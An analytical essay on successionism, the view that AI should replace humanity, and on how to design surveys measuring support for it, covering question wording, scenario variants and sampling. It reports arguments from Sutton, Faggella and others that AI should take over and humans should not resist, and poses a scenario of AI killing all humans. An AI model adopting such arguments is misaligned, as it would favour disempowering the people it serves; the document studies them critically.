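# Surveying whether advanced AI should replace humanity: how to ask, whom to ask, and how informed they must be

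## The view that AI should replace humanity, and what a survey of it can show

Successionism is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) should, or may rightly, take humanity's place as the leading form of life, even if humans die out. Its best-known adherents are researchers and entrepreneurs in and around the technology industry. They usually imagine the successor as a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Successionism is a judgment about what would be good or permissible, not a forecast. Many people expect AI to displace humans but dread it, so they are not successionists.

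"Replacement" here means an outcome in which AI systems continue civilization and humans either no longer exist or no longer affect its course. These fates are very different, so it matters which one a speaker means. The second is close to disempowerment, in which humans survive but permanently lose control over their future.

Some people want to become the successor themselves. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) distinguishes people who would build independent machines to displace us from those who hope to merge with machines or upload their minds into computers. Many in the second group object strongly to the first. Torres, a fierce critic of both, thinks ordinary humans would die out either way, because enhanced beings would have no reason to keep them around. Some who look forward to such beings say they could coexist with ordinary humans.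 Wanting to live forever as software does not by itself make someone a successionist in the sense used here.

### The arguments for succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning (training a program by trial, error and reward), argues that succession is inevitable. He gave four reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. First, no government or other body speaks for humanity as a whole, so nobody can impose a common decision about how the world should run. Second, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. Sutton concludes that either AI or humans augmented by AI will take over.

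The last step looks the weakest, because among humans, at least, power is only loosely related to intelligence. Even if all four steps hold, they amount to a forecast, and Sutton also makes a claim about how people should respond. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) suggests viewing AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says people should therefore embrace it with courage and pride. He expects superintelligent agents to take several decades and the outcome to be an "unalloyed good", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, a Singapore university's account of another talk.

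Part of the argument rests on a moral claim about the machines. In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, a report from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, Sutton argues that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical, and that humans should not resist their rise. The other part rests on a claim about what is worth saving. Sutton told the magazine Jacobin, for *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), that biological extinction is "not the point", since our understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

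Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, argues from value and hardly relies on inevitability. He runs a podcast series called "Worthy Successor" about posthuman intelligences that, as he puts it in *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, "deserve to steer the future". In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel reports the case he made to a symposium in New York. He argued that perhaps nothing that exists is rarer or worth more than consciousness, by which he means being able to have experiences and to matter morally. He likens it to a flame, and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. If an AI could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of bliss that no human can imagine, he thinks people should let it. In his view, refusing would tie every moral hope to "23 chromosomes".

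That argument depends on the successor being worthy. For Faggella, a worthy successor must be conscious, because a highly intelligent machine with no inner experience would end what he wants to see continue. Nobody yet knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious. So a person could accept everything Faggella says about a worthy successor and still oppose every AI that companies are now building.

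The third argument is more of an accusation. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" in 2015. According to Vox, Page thought we should let digital minds take over, and Musk disagreed. The story comes from other people, so we can only guess at Page's reasoning. The word comes from the debate over animals, where it means prejudice in favour of one's own species, by analogy with racism. David A. Price, in a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, describes how people who hold this view extend the idea to machines. They argue that silicon and biology are only different materials for a mind to run on, so a biological mind is worth no more than a digital one.

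Even if that is true, it does not follow that AI should replace humanity. If two kinds of mind have equal worth, that is a reason against wiping out either of them. Opposing prejudice against cows, for example, does not commit a person to replacing people with cows. To get from equality to succession, Page's side needs a further premise, such as that the digital minds would be better than ours, or that there would be vastly more of them and that numbers count. Faggella's argument begins with that premise.

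### The replies

Samuel's own answer in Vox is that things are always valuable *to* someone, not from some cosmic vantage point, and that humans are valuable to humans. If she is right, "the universe would be better off" has no clear meaning until somebody says who it would be better for.

A successionist can reasonably answer that conscious machines would be someone too, and that their lives would be valuable to them. But the people who would make way for these machines already exist, unlike the machines. Population ethicists have long disputed whether never creating a possible being wrongs it, and a successionist who relies on the welfare of future machines has to take a side. Samuel concedes to successionists that humans have never been a fixed category, and that nobody should expect them to look the same in a million years.

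The obvious reply to Sutton comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who observed that we can't conclude what ought to be from facts alone, without a premise about what is valuable. Death is also inevitable, but few people take that as a reason to hasten it. Sutton could say that he is only recommending a good attitude toward something that will happen anyway. But his advice not to resist goes beyond an attitude, and it makes sense only if resistance might achieve something.

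Another objection is that most of the people an AI would replace have never heard of the idea, let alone agreed to it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, told Jacobin that what Page and Sutton want is "playing dice with humanity's future" and that he would like to see it criminalized. Successionists can reply that every generation gives way to the next without anyone's permission. The comparison is weak because parents mostly want children, raise them, and would have died anyway, whereas a successor AI might replace people early and against their will.

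### Who holds the view

The symposium where Faggella spoke took place in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences, and Samuel's account of it in Vox is among the most detailed descriptions of a gathering of successionists. Samuel could attend the invitation-only event on condition that she named only the keynote speakers. Attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Faggella's talk drew loud applause. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with" humans not surviving, since AIs have learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

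That remark is about full replacement, with humans gone. It shows that some people sincerely hold this view, including at least one at a leading company, but not how many do. Faggella chose whom to invite, and those who accepted were willing to spend a day on the subject, so any percentage measured among the guests would suffer from selection bias, the error that arises when people who take part differ from those who do not in the opinion being measured. Even these guests disagreed. Some wanted to upgrade the human species. A biologist hoped to merge humans with AI and thought that only a select group would make it through. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that AI should stay a tool.

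Faggella told Carson that this was "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with him. Samuel writes that successionism is not a fringe view. Both may be right, since "fringe" can mean that a view has few holders or that its holders have little power. In Price's essay, as quoted by Slashdot, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier says that the believers are few but sit "in stations of great influence". This is plausible, but Lanier offers no count either.

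Other reports from inside the industry are similar. The writer Jasmine Sun has interviewed people who build AI, and *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* describes a "smaller group" with what she calls "successionist-lite" views, meaning that they are indifferent to AIs running things in place of humans, or even prefer it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recounts a conversation with an employee of a big AI lab who expects a benevolent AI to rule us all permanently, and adds that after three weeks in San Francisco she finds such thinking "not unusual". Both accounts are about who is in control, so they are evidence about disempowerment more than extinction. Teslo's lab employee also said plainly that AI rule was not his preferred outcome, though he feared something worse.

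Public remarks are no easier to count. In October 2026 Musk, whom Page had called a speciesist, posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed.) Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace our species. He may have meant that. Anyone who counts successionists by collecting quotations has to interpret many such remarks, usually from people who like to provoke.

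Asking people directly whether humanity should survive helps up to a point. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts an exchange in which the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated at length and objected that there were "so many questions implicit in this". When Douthat then asked whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes and immediately added that he wanted people to be able to transform their whole bodies, hearts and minds. A questionnaire would have recorded only the yes, without his hesitation or what he added.

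### What numbers could settle

One reason to count how many people favour replacement is the dispute between Faggella and Samuel. If one AI researcher in two hundred favours it, critics may be giving a rare view too much attention, but if one in ten does, a large laboratory will employ many people who hold it.

A second reason is the suspicion that people who build AI want something different from everyone else. Sun argues that so few people are skilled enough to build the most advanced systems that their personal beliefs could shape decisions for the whole of civilization. In *Building an unpopular world*, Teslo (2026) describes an interview with Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, who expected AI to make nearly everyone unemployable. He agreed that people should be angry with him, but the anger did not trouble him much. "We live in a bubble," he said. "I won't meet those people." Lin was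 talking about jobs, but a similar gap could well exist on replacement, and a survey could find it only by asking AI developers and the public the same question.

Whether a survey could provide a mandate is a harder question. Teslo thinks it unfair to impose something so momentous on people who have had no say, and she draws on a poll of Americans about the futures that AI companies present as success. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis had his lecture audiences vote on whether to build godlike machines. But even if a well-run survey found a majority in favour of building successors, that would not be a mandate. Respondents' answers do not bind anyone, respondents can change their minds a week later, and it is not obvious that a majority can consent to extinction on behalf of everyone else.

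A survey can show how common a view is, who holds it, and whether it is spreading, but not whether it is right. If nine in ten philosophers endorsed Faggella's argument, that would be a good reason to reread it, but it would still depend on there being a conscious machine and on a defence of its account of value. If most of the public found the view repugnant, as Samuel supposes the average person would, Sutton could reply that most people have not thought about it. The consent objection is the exception, because it depends partly on what people want, which a survey can measure. Solid evidence that most people reject replacement would strengthen that objection considerably, but it would not be evidence for or against Sutton's forecast.

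A survey's *population* is the whole group it is about, such as American adults or researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. In a *probability sample*, every member of that population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, which allows a pollster to generalize from the sample to the population. An *opt-in sample* consists of people who chose to take part, such as members of a paid online panel or readers of a website. *Weighting* means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. It cannot correct a mismatch on a trait that nobody measured, such as enthusiasm for AI. The *margin of error* is the allowance for chance variation in who is selected. At the usual 95% confidence level, for a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, it is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).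 With 1,000 respondents, that is about 3 percentage points either way when opinion splits evenly, and about 0.9 points when only 2% agree. The formula makes no allowance for respondents who misread the question. Since 2% of 1,000 is only 20 people, another 20 who agreed by mistake would double the result to 4%, outside that margin.

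## Writing the question: what it measures and how wording changes the answer

Suppose a pollster asks a thousand people "Should AI replace humanity?" and 4% say yes. Some of those forty people may be successionists. Others may have been thinking about jobs, since "replace" is the everyday word for what a self-service till does to a cashier. A few may have meant only that it will happen, because "should" can express a forecast, as in "the parcel should arrive on Tuesday". The people who said no may also have had different reasons. One may object to mass killing but not to a gentle and voluntary end, while another finds the idea too silly to consider. The pollster can't separate these groups afterwards, so the question has to be worded to distinguish them.

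### Expecting replacement and wanting it

Polls that mention AI and extinction often measure only what people expect. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June 2026, in which 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. The "don't care" in the title is based on a different question, in which only 6% of the voters named AI as one of their top two issues. But someone can be terrified of extinction and still rank the cost of living higher, especially if she doubts that any politician can do much about AI.

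What people expect can differ greatly from what they want. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports a poll in which around half of respondents expected companies to develop advanced AI "quickly with minimal safeguards", but only 5% wanted it "as quickly as possible". The institute campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, and it asked about the pace of development, not about replacing humanity. Still, reporting only the expectation would have badly misrepresented what Americans wanted.

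One remedy is to ask people separately how likely they think an outcome is and how much they would value it. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) did this, asking academic AI experts and members of the public to rate 71 statements about AI. The public thought "AI will destroy humanity" was more likely than the experts did. Without the separate value rating, a careless reader could mistake a high likelihood score on that statement for enthusiasm.

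Some statements mix a prediction with a preference, so no answer to them would be usable. Larry Page, as Torres quotes him, considers digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. A respondent who thinks AI will inevitably displace us, but hates the thought, would agree with "natural" and disagree with "desirable". Survey researchers call such an item double-barrelled and fix it by splitting it into two questions.

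People can also want an outcome without thinking that anyone has the right to bring it about. Someone could agree with Faggella that a universe full of blissful machines would be better than ours and still think no company has the right to build them while most people object. A survey therefore needs at least three questions where most pollsters would write one: how likely replacement is, whether it would be better than the alternative, and whether it would be permissible to bring it about.

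### What the scenario has to settle

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, calls the statement "I oppose human extinction" meaningless until the speaker clears up two ambiguities. One is what counts as human. Most people mean our species, but many futurists count any successor as part of humanity, even an entirely nonbiological one. By their definition, *Homo sapiens* could vanish next century without humanity going extinct, so a successionist could truthfully tell a pollster that he opposes human extinction. The other is which part of extinction the speaker opposes. Someone may oppose the process of going extinct, which may involve terror and early death, without opposing the state that follows, in which there are no more people.

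Existing definitions of extinction are little help in wording a question about replacement by AI. In 2021 Torres asked philosophers about 50 questions on extinction, and explained in the comments under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* that most concerned "terminal extinction", in which the population falls to zero, stays there, and leaves no successors. Others concerned "phyletic extinction", in which *Homo sapiens* turns into a new posthuman species. Replacement by independent machines fits neither definition, because it leaves successors who are not our descendants.

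When a survey question leaves out details, respondents may fill them in themselves. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people about extinction in general terms and also asked what they had been assuming. Most had pictured a catastrophe that caused a great deal of suffering and killed everyone alive. Respondents split roughly evenly on whether it was sudden or gradual. They judged a painful extinction worse than a painless one, though on average they thought even the painless one was bad. These questions did not involve an AI successor. But if people picture mass death when they hear "extinction", many will probably do the same when they hear "AI replaces humanity", and a successionist could fairly object that their answers were about the deaths rather than the replacement.

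The first detail to specify is therefore how humanity ends. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) explains that philosophers disagree sharply about how much this matters. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only insofar as it involves suffering or early death, so it would not be bad at all if everybody freely decided not to have children. Torres holds a view of this kind. On further-loss views, the absence of people is bad in itself, or because of what disappears with them. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy but thought that if everyone refused to have children it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Torres and Sidgwick would both condemn an AI that killed everyone, but they would give opposite answers to a survey question about extinction through voluntary childlessness.

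In other scenarios, humans don't die out in the ordinary sense. They might merge with machines, and respondents would have to decide whether the results are still people. Or they might live comfortably while AI systems make every important decision. A survey should distinguish this kind of disempowerment from extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a well-known survey that asked AI researchers for a single probability of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the answers don't show how likely respondents thought each outcome was.

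The question also needs to describe the successor, and further-loss views suggest which traits matter. If extinction is bad because it prevents a vast number of happy lives, then only a happy, conscious successor makes up for the loss. Some philosophers instead stress unfinished projects, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, which a machine could perhaps finish without feeling anything. Others stress that humans may be the only beings in the universe that can act for moral reasons, and for them the successor would have to be a moral agent. A respondent who hears only "AI" has to guess which of these traits the successor has, and will probably draw on films or the chatbots she knows.

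But a question can also include too much information. Faggella, as quoted by Torres, defines a worthy successor as having more "moral value than all of humanity". A pollster who copied that phrase into a question would give respondents the answer. It is fairer to describe the machines as conscious and happy and let respondents judge what that is worth.

Third, a question should make clear what a world without humanity is being compared with. One item in the philosophers' survey read, "A world without humanity would, all things considered, be good." A reader on Daily Nous could not tell whether Torres meant that such a world would be better than nothing or better than a world with people in it. Torres promised to try to fix it. Another item attributed extinction to "bad decisions and incompetent actions", and a reader objected that anybody who welcomed extinction would call those decisions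 wise. According to Torres, a large number of philosophers had reviewed the questions beforehand and none had complained. Asking ten respondents to think aloud as they answered might well have caught both problems.

A survey question about replacing humanity should therefore specify the alternative. People will give very different answers if asked whether replacement is better than human life continuing as it is now, better than a dead planet, or better than a human utopia. Successionists seldom make the last comparison.

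Finally, scenarios can differ in who decides. AI may replace humanity after a worldwide vote, because a few firms went ahead, or by force. This difference matters for the objection that people never agreed to be replaced.

### Five versions of one question

A pollster could write a base scenario and then change a single sentence at a time. A possible base would be:

> Imagine the world two hundred years from now. AI systems run it and carry on science, art and exploration. They are conscious, and most of them enjoy their lives. People had voted in a worldwide referendum to hand control to them. After that, people freely chose to have fewer and fewer children, and now no humans remain. Without the AI systems, human life would have gone on much as it does today.
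>
> Compared with what would have happened otherwise, is this much better, somewhat better, about equally good, somewhat worse, or much worse?

The respondent should also be able to answer "don't know". The pollster gives each respondent one version at random, from these five:

1. The base scenario, as above.
2. Killing. The sentence about children becomes: "After that, the AI systems killed all humans, quickly and without pain."
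3. No consciousness. The sentence about consciousness becomes: "They are highly intelligent but not conscious, and they feel nothing."
4. A doomed humanity. The last sentence of the scenario becomes: "Without the AI systems, humans would have died out by now anyway, and nothing intelligent would have come after them."
5. No vote. The sentence about the referendum becomes: "A few companies had handed control to them without asking anyone else."

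Suppose 12% call the base scenario better and 2% say so when the machines kill everyone. Then most of the approval depends on how humanity ends, and a headline about people who "want AI to replace humanity" would have to mention that most of them want it only if nobody is killed. If both figures are 2%, people object to a world without humans, or they reject the scenario as a whole. Unlike chosen childlessness, killing both shortens lives and overrides people's wishes. A version in which the AI systems secretly make everyone infertile would help separate these two effects, because it overrides people's wishes without shortening their lives.

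If approval falls sharply when the machines feel nothing, people who approve of the base scenario share Faggella's condition that a worthy successor be conscious. If approval stays the same, they may value knowledge and achievement more than experience. Or they may have skimmed the sentence, so the pollster should ask afterwards whether the machines in the story were conscious.

The doomed-humanity version will probably win the most approval, and it is also the easiest to misuse. Someone may prefer leaving thinking machines behind to leaving nothing, without believing that machines should replace a humanity that could survive. If approval appears only in this version, successionism has very little support. A gap in approval between the referendum version and the companies version would measure how much consent matters to people when the result is the same.

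The base scenario is about as favorable to successionism as a plausible scenario can be. Including it means successionists can't object that the survey caricatures their view, but the level of support it finds is closer to the maximum across plausible scenarios than to the average. A pollster who is also interested in disempowerment could add a version in which humans still live in comfort but decide nothing, and should report its results separately.

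Testing five versions takes a lot of respondents. With 1,000 people, 200 read each version. When opinion splits evenly, chance alone can make the results of two versions differ by about 10 percentage points (1.96 × √(2 × 0.25/200)). When only about 5% approve, chance can make them differ by about 4 points, so the survey could easily miss a real difference between 5% and 8%. Comparing average ratings on the five-point scale makes better use of the data than comparing the shares who approve.

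If every respondent sees all five versions, an earlier question can change the answer to a later one. Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be this century before reducing the risk became society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%, but it was 9.5% among those who had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. Similarly, respondents who have just read the version in which people are killed may judge the version in which people choose not to have children more favorably. If money is short, the pollster can still show everyone all the versions, in random order, and treat the first answer as the main result.

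### What happened when researchers varied an extinction scenario

The best evidence that such details matter comes from *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), which adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly anyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst, but Parfit asked which step is bigger. He expected most people to choose the step from peace to 99%, where almost all the deaths occur. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was far bigger, because only extinction rules out everyone who might have lived later.

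Schubert and colleagues replaced peace with "no catastrophe" and the war with "a catastrophe", and lowered 99% to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible. They recruited 1,251 people in Britain through Prolific, an online panel, and randomly assigned each to one of five versions. They then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and everyone dying worst then said which step was the greater increase in badness. The researchers counted participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the step from 80% to 100%.

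| Version | What participants read | Uniquely bad, UK | Uniquely bad, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's population | 23% | 19% |
| Animals | The catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilization | The catastrophe leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| Salience | The control text, plus a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
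| Utopia | Any humans who survive go on to a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

Responses to the bare version confirmed Parfit's guess about most people. But within the same survey, the share who found extinction uniquely bad ranged from a small minority to a large majority, depending on the wording. The zebra and sterility versions both make the immediate deaths less prominent, and both raised that share, though in the American sample the effect of the sterility version fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers conclude that people who read the bare version concentrate on the victims and neglect what comes later. In both countries, participants who did better on a short test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

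The utopia text that produced the large jump to 77% changed several things at once. It promised a future without war, crime or sadness, and it guaranteed that the survivors of the 80% catastrophe would recover, which the control text left open. Participants who read the control text and doubted that the remaining 20% could rebuild had little reason to see a great difference between 80% and 100%. So the figures do not show how much of the jump came from the promised happiness and how much from the guarantee. The reminder in the salience version has a different weakness, because telling people to "remember to consider" something suggests which answer the researcher hopes to hear.

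Only those who gave the expected ranking answered the main question. This excluded 44 of 257 people in the British control group and 33 of 248 in the utopia group. Even if all 44 would have called extinction uniquely bad and none of the 33 would have, the utopia effect would remain large, with shares of 37% and 67%. Under the same assumption, the effect of the reminder almost disappears, at 37% against 39%. The exclusion makes sense for a study of Parfit's problem, but a survey about replacement should not copy it. Although some of the excluded people will have clicked carelessly, others may sincerely believe that the death of everyone is not the worst outcome, and their views are among the most important for such a survey to record.

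None of the scenarios with human victims gave humanity a successor, and the utopia text added that "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". Successionists think an AI could prevent exactly that loss. The experiments therefore show how much answers about extinction depend on wording, but they are not evidence for or against replacement. A sixth version could easily include a successor: everyone dies, but AI systems preserve what humans knew and made, and go on to live for a very long time in a far better future. If many fewer people then found extinction uniquely bad, that would mean a machine could carry on much of what people had objected to losing.

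A further experiment suggests that settled opinions are harder to move. Schubert and colleagues recruited people through the newsletter of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources) and through social media groups about reducing the risk of extinction. They kept the 71 who passed an attention check and named reducing such risks as their most important cause. Among those who gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad on the bare wording and 95% on the utopian one, a difference that could easily be chance. The groups had only 28 and 37 people, and 86% leaves little room for an increase. Still, these people had thought about the problem before, and most did not need the utopian wording to find extinction uniquely bad. The researchers also tested students at Oxford, who responded to the utopian wording much as the general public did.

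### Rewording a pleasant future

Wording does not always change answers in the direction the writer expects. Starting in early 2025, the AI researcher Leo Gao paid an online polling service to ask Americans odd questions, with a few hundred respondents for each. In one poll he described a world in which everyone could work on whatever they wanted, for as long as they wanted, and live well, while robots did everything people would rather not do. Of the respondents, 51% thought this would make the world better and 25% opposed it.

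Gao had expected at least 80% support. He suspected that mentioning robots had made people think of lost jobs, so he rewrote the question to make the goods appear by magic, at nobody's expense. Support fell to 38% and opposition rose to 34%. He tried again, with everyone earning ten times as much after inflation, and got 39% in favour and 19% against. With samples of 200 to 500, two versions could differ by six to ten points by chance, so the fall from 51% to 38% is probably real. Its cause is less clear, because Gao removed the robots and added the magic at the same time.

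Perhaps some of his respondents understood the question and did not like the idea of a life without necessary work. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, a survey of people in many countries, 52% preferred a society that guarantees jobs and 39% preferred one that guarantees an income. In North America the split was closer, at 47% to 41%. It is natural for survey writers to reword a question until the results stop looking absurd to them, but in a survey about replacement, this would hide any real difference between the public and the AI industry.

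In another of Gao's polls, changing the wording hardly changed the answers. He asked whether people would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth if they could change their minds at any time, and two-thirds said yes. Those who had doubts mentioned overpopulation and inequality, so he ran a version in which both problems were already solved, and got almost the same result. Gao guesses that the real objection was a general feeling rather than either problem. Another possible explanation is that people found the stipulation irrelevant, because he had asked what they themselves would choose, and one more person living forever would not overcrowd the planet. A pollster should likewise not treat answers to "Would you be willing to make way for conscious machines?" and "Would the world be better if humanity made way for them?" as interchangeable, because only the first asks about a personal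 choice.

Differences between small percentages are especially easy to exaggerate. When Gao asked about building superintelligent AI, 6% called it a good idea. When he asked about AI that keeps improving itself, which many researchers consider the most likely route to superintelligence, 12% did. The difference is only six points, close to what chance could produce, but someone who wanted an alarming headline could say that support had doubled.

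Gao's polling service reviewed questions before running them and objected to a clause telling respondents that they could die at any time, so his question about immortality speaks of changing one's mind instead. A pollster who wants to ask about an AI that painlessly kills everyone should find out early whether the polling service will accept the wording, since a euphemism would ruin the comparison.

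### People who will not play along

A hypothetical question works only if respondents accept its premise while they answer. Some answer "no" to "Would it be better if...?" because they think the scenario could never happen, and the pollster mistakes this for a moral objection. Others distrust the scenario. If it gives everyone ten times the income with no downside, respondents may reasonably suspect a catch and answer about that instead.

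Nobody seems to know how common this is in surveys about AI, but there is reason to expect it. Only 25% of Gao's respondents in mid-2025, and 35% about half a year later, thought the superhuman AI he described would ever be possible. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the American public, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI with subjective experience would never exist. So a scenario with a conscious, superintelligent successor requires many people to suppose two things they doubt.

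To limit this problem, the pollster can let respondents say that they cannot imagine the scenario, which is different from "don't know". After the main question, she can also ask whether anything like the scenario could ever happen, and report the results separately for those who think it could. Excluding the doubters altogether would be a mistake, because people who find conscious machines plausible may well be fonder of AI in general, and a figure based only on them would suffer from selection bias.

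She can also include a harmless hypothetical as a control, such as a free pill that cures every disease and has no side effects. If a fifth of respondents say the pill would make the world worse, suspicion may account for about 20 percentage points of the opposition to any strange scenario. Gao's offer of ten times the income is close to such a control, and 19% opposed it, though some of them may have had economic reasons. She can correct for careless approval too, since anybody who approves of every scenario on the list, including the killing, has probably not read it.

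### Changing the successor

No published experiment appears to have varied the traits of an AI that replaces humanity. The closest ones vary an AI's traits but measure other things, usually how conscious the AI seems to people or how much moral concern they think it deserves.

*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports five experiments in which a total of 3,455 participants imagined meeting future AI systems. Even when the AI behaved, looked and functioned exactly like a human, people on average rated it about as conscious as an ant and far less conscious than a chimpanzee. Many respondents will therefore not believe a survey scenario that says the AIs "are conscious". Ratings rose when experts vouched for the system's consciousness, so adding an expert endorsement to the scenario might help people accept the premise. But it might also make the whole case for the machines sound authoritative,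 and so persuade respondents of more than the pollster intended.

The average also hides how divided participants were about the more advanced systems, which many rated very low and many others very high. If answers about replacement are split in the same way, a mean near the middle would describe almost nobody, so the pollster should publish the full distribution.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) separately varied whether an AI was sentient (able to feel) and whether it was autonomous (able to govern itself). Sentience changed people's reactions more. A pollster who can vary only one trait of the successor therefore has some reason to choose sentience, although people may think harder about autonomy when the machine is about to run the world than they did in these experiments.

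With a larger budget, researchers can vary many traits together. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) varied 11 features of AI systems in a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge descriptions whose traits the researcher has combined at random. Since every trait appears alongside many combinations of the others, the researcher can estimate how much each one changes the answer on average. The same design would suit questions about replacement, with the successor's consciousness, happiness, values and origin as the traits. The outcome measure would have to change, however, because a person may think it very wrong to harm a conscious machine and still not want it to take humanity's place.

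In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, the largest effect came from a story in which a human gradually turned into the AI and kept their memories and other psychological traits. In a survey about replacement, a scenario in which people slowly become machines changes how humanity ends and apparently also makes the successors seem more conscious. If that scenario wins more approval than one about independent machines, the pollster will not know which difference was responsible unless she also asked respondents how conscious they thought the successors were.

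## Sampling the general public, and what the public has said

No poll of a nationally representative sample appears to have asked whether AI should replace humanity. Pollsters have asked whether human extinction would be bad, whether anyone should build superintelligence, and how people feel about AI in general. Polls that use the word "replace" are usually about work. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a US survey from May 2026 in which 64% agreed that AI would undermine our sense of purpose "by replacing human beings in most tasks". The other 36% preferred a statement that AI would free people to find greater purpose, but a successionist could have chosen either statement.

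### How pollsters find respondents

A pollster who wants to know what a whole country thinks can use a probability panel. The organization that runs it draws home addresses at random and invites an adult at each one, by mail, to join. People without internet access get a tablet or answer by phone. The Pew Research Center and NORC, two American research organizations, run such panels. Since nobody can join without an invitation, AI enthusiasts can't sign themselves up. Some selection bias remains because most people invited refuse or drop out, and only a few in a hundred answer any given survey.

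An opt-in panel, whose members usually sign up for small payments, is much cheaper. Gao paid his polling service 23 cents per answer, and at that price a pollster can afford an experiment with five versions of a scenario. But members earn more per hour if they rush, and some lie about themselves to qualify for more surveys.

A poll's description does not always reveal which kind of panel the pollster used. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens about the end of the human race, and its note on methods mentions "a random sample". YouGov drew that sample from people in a large census survey, then looked for similar people in its own opt-in panel, so those who answered were volunteers. The word "representative" can be just as misleading, since it often means only that the sample matches the census on a few traits.

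### What weighting can and can't repair

In YouGov's poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Imagine a town where half the adults are under 30, half are 65 or over, and each group is as concerned as in YouGov's poll. An online poll of the town gets 80 young respondents and 20 older ones, of whom 54 in total are concerned. The pollster knows from the census that each group should make up half the sample, so she counts each young respondent as 0.625 of a person (50/80) and each older one as 2.5 people (50/20). The weighted figure is 45%, which matches the true figure for the town.

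This correction reduces precision, because a few older people now stand in for many. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 100²/156.25 = 64, so the 100 interviews give about as much precision as 64 from a sample that needed no weighting.

The correction also assumes that the 20 older people in the poll think like the older people who never joined the panel, but they may not. They are comfortable online and probably use AI more than their neighbours do. This matters because 63% of the regular users of AI tools YouGov surveyed were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. If a panel attracts too many AI users of every age, weighting by age doesn't correct the excess. The pollster could also weight by AI use, but she would need a reliable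 figure for how many people in the country use AI, and the census doesn't provide one.

Survey results can depend on where the sample comes from. The Sentience Institute has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. For its newest wave, in late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, put the same questions to two samples of Americans. Ipsos and other commercial panels supplied 1,099 people who closely matched the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. Prolific supplied 1,510 people through its "Representative Sample" option. After weighting, the two samples still differed significantly on 82% of the questions. For example, 66% of the Ipsos and commercial panel sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 57% of the Prolific sample.

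Both samples had about the right mix of ages and sexes. But 64% of the Prolific sample had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the other sample, and 36% had no religion, compared with 22%. The Prolific sample was also more liberal and better educated.

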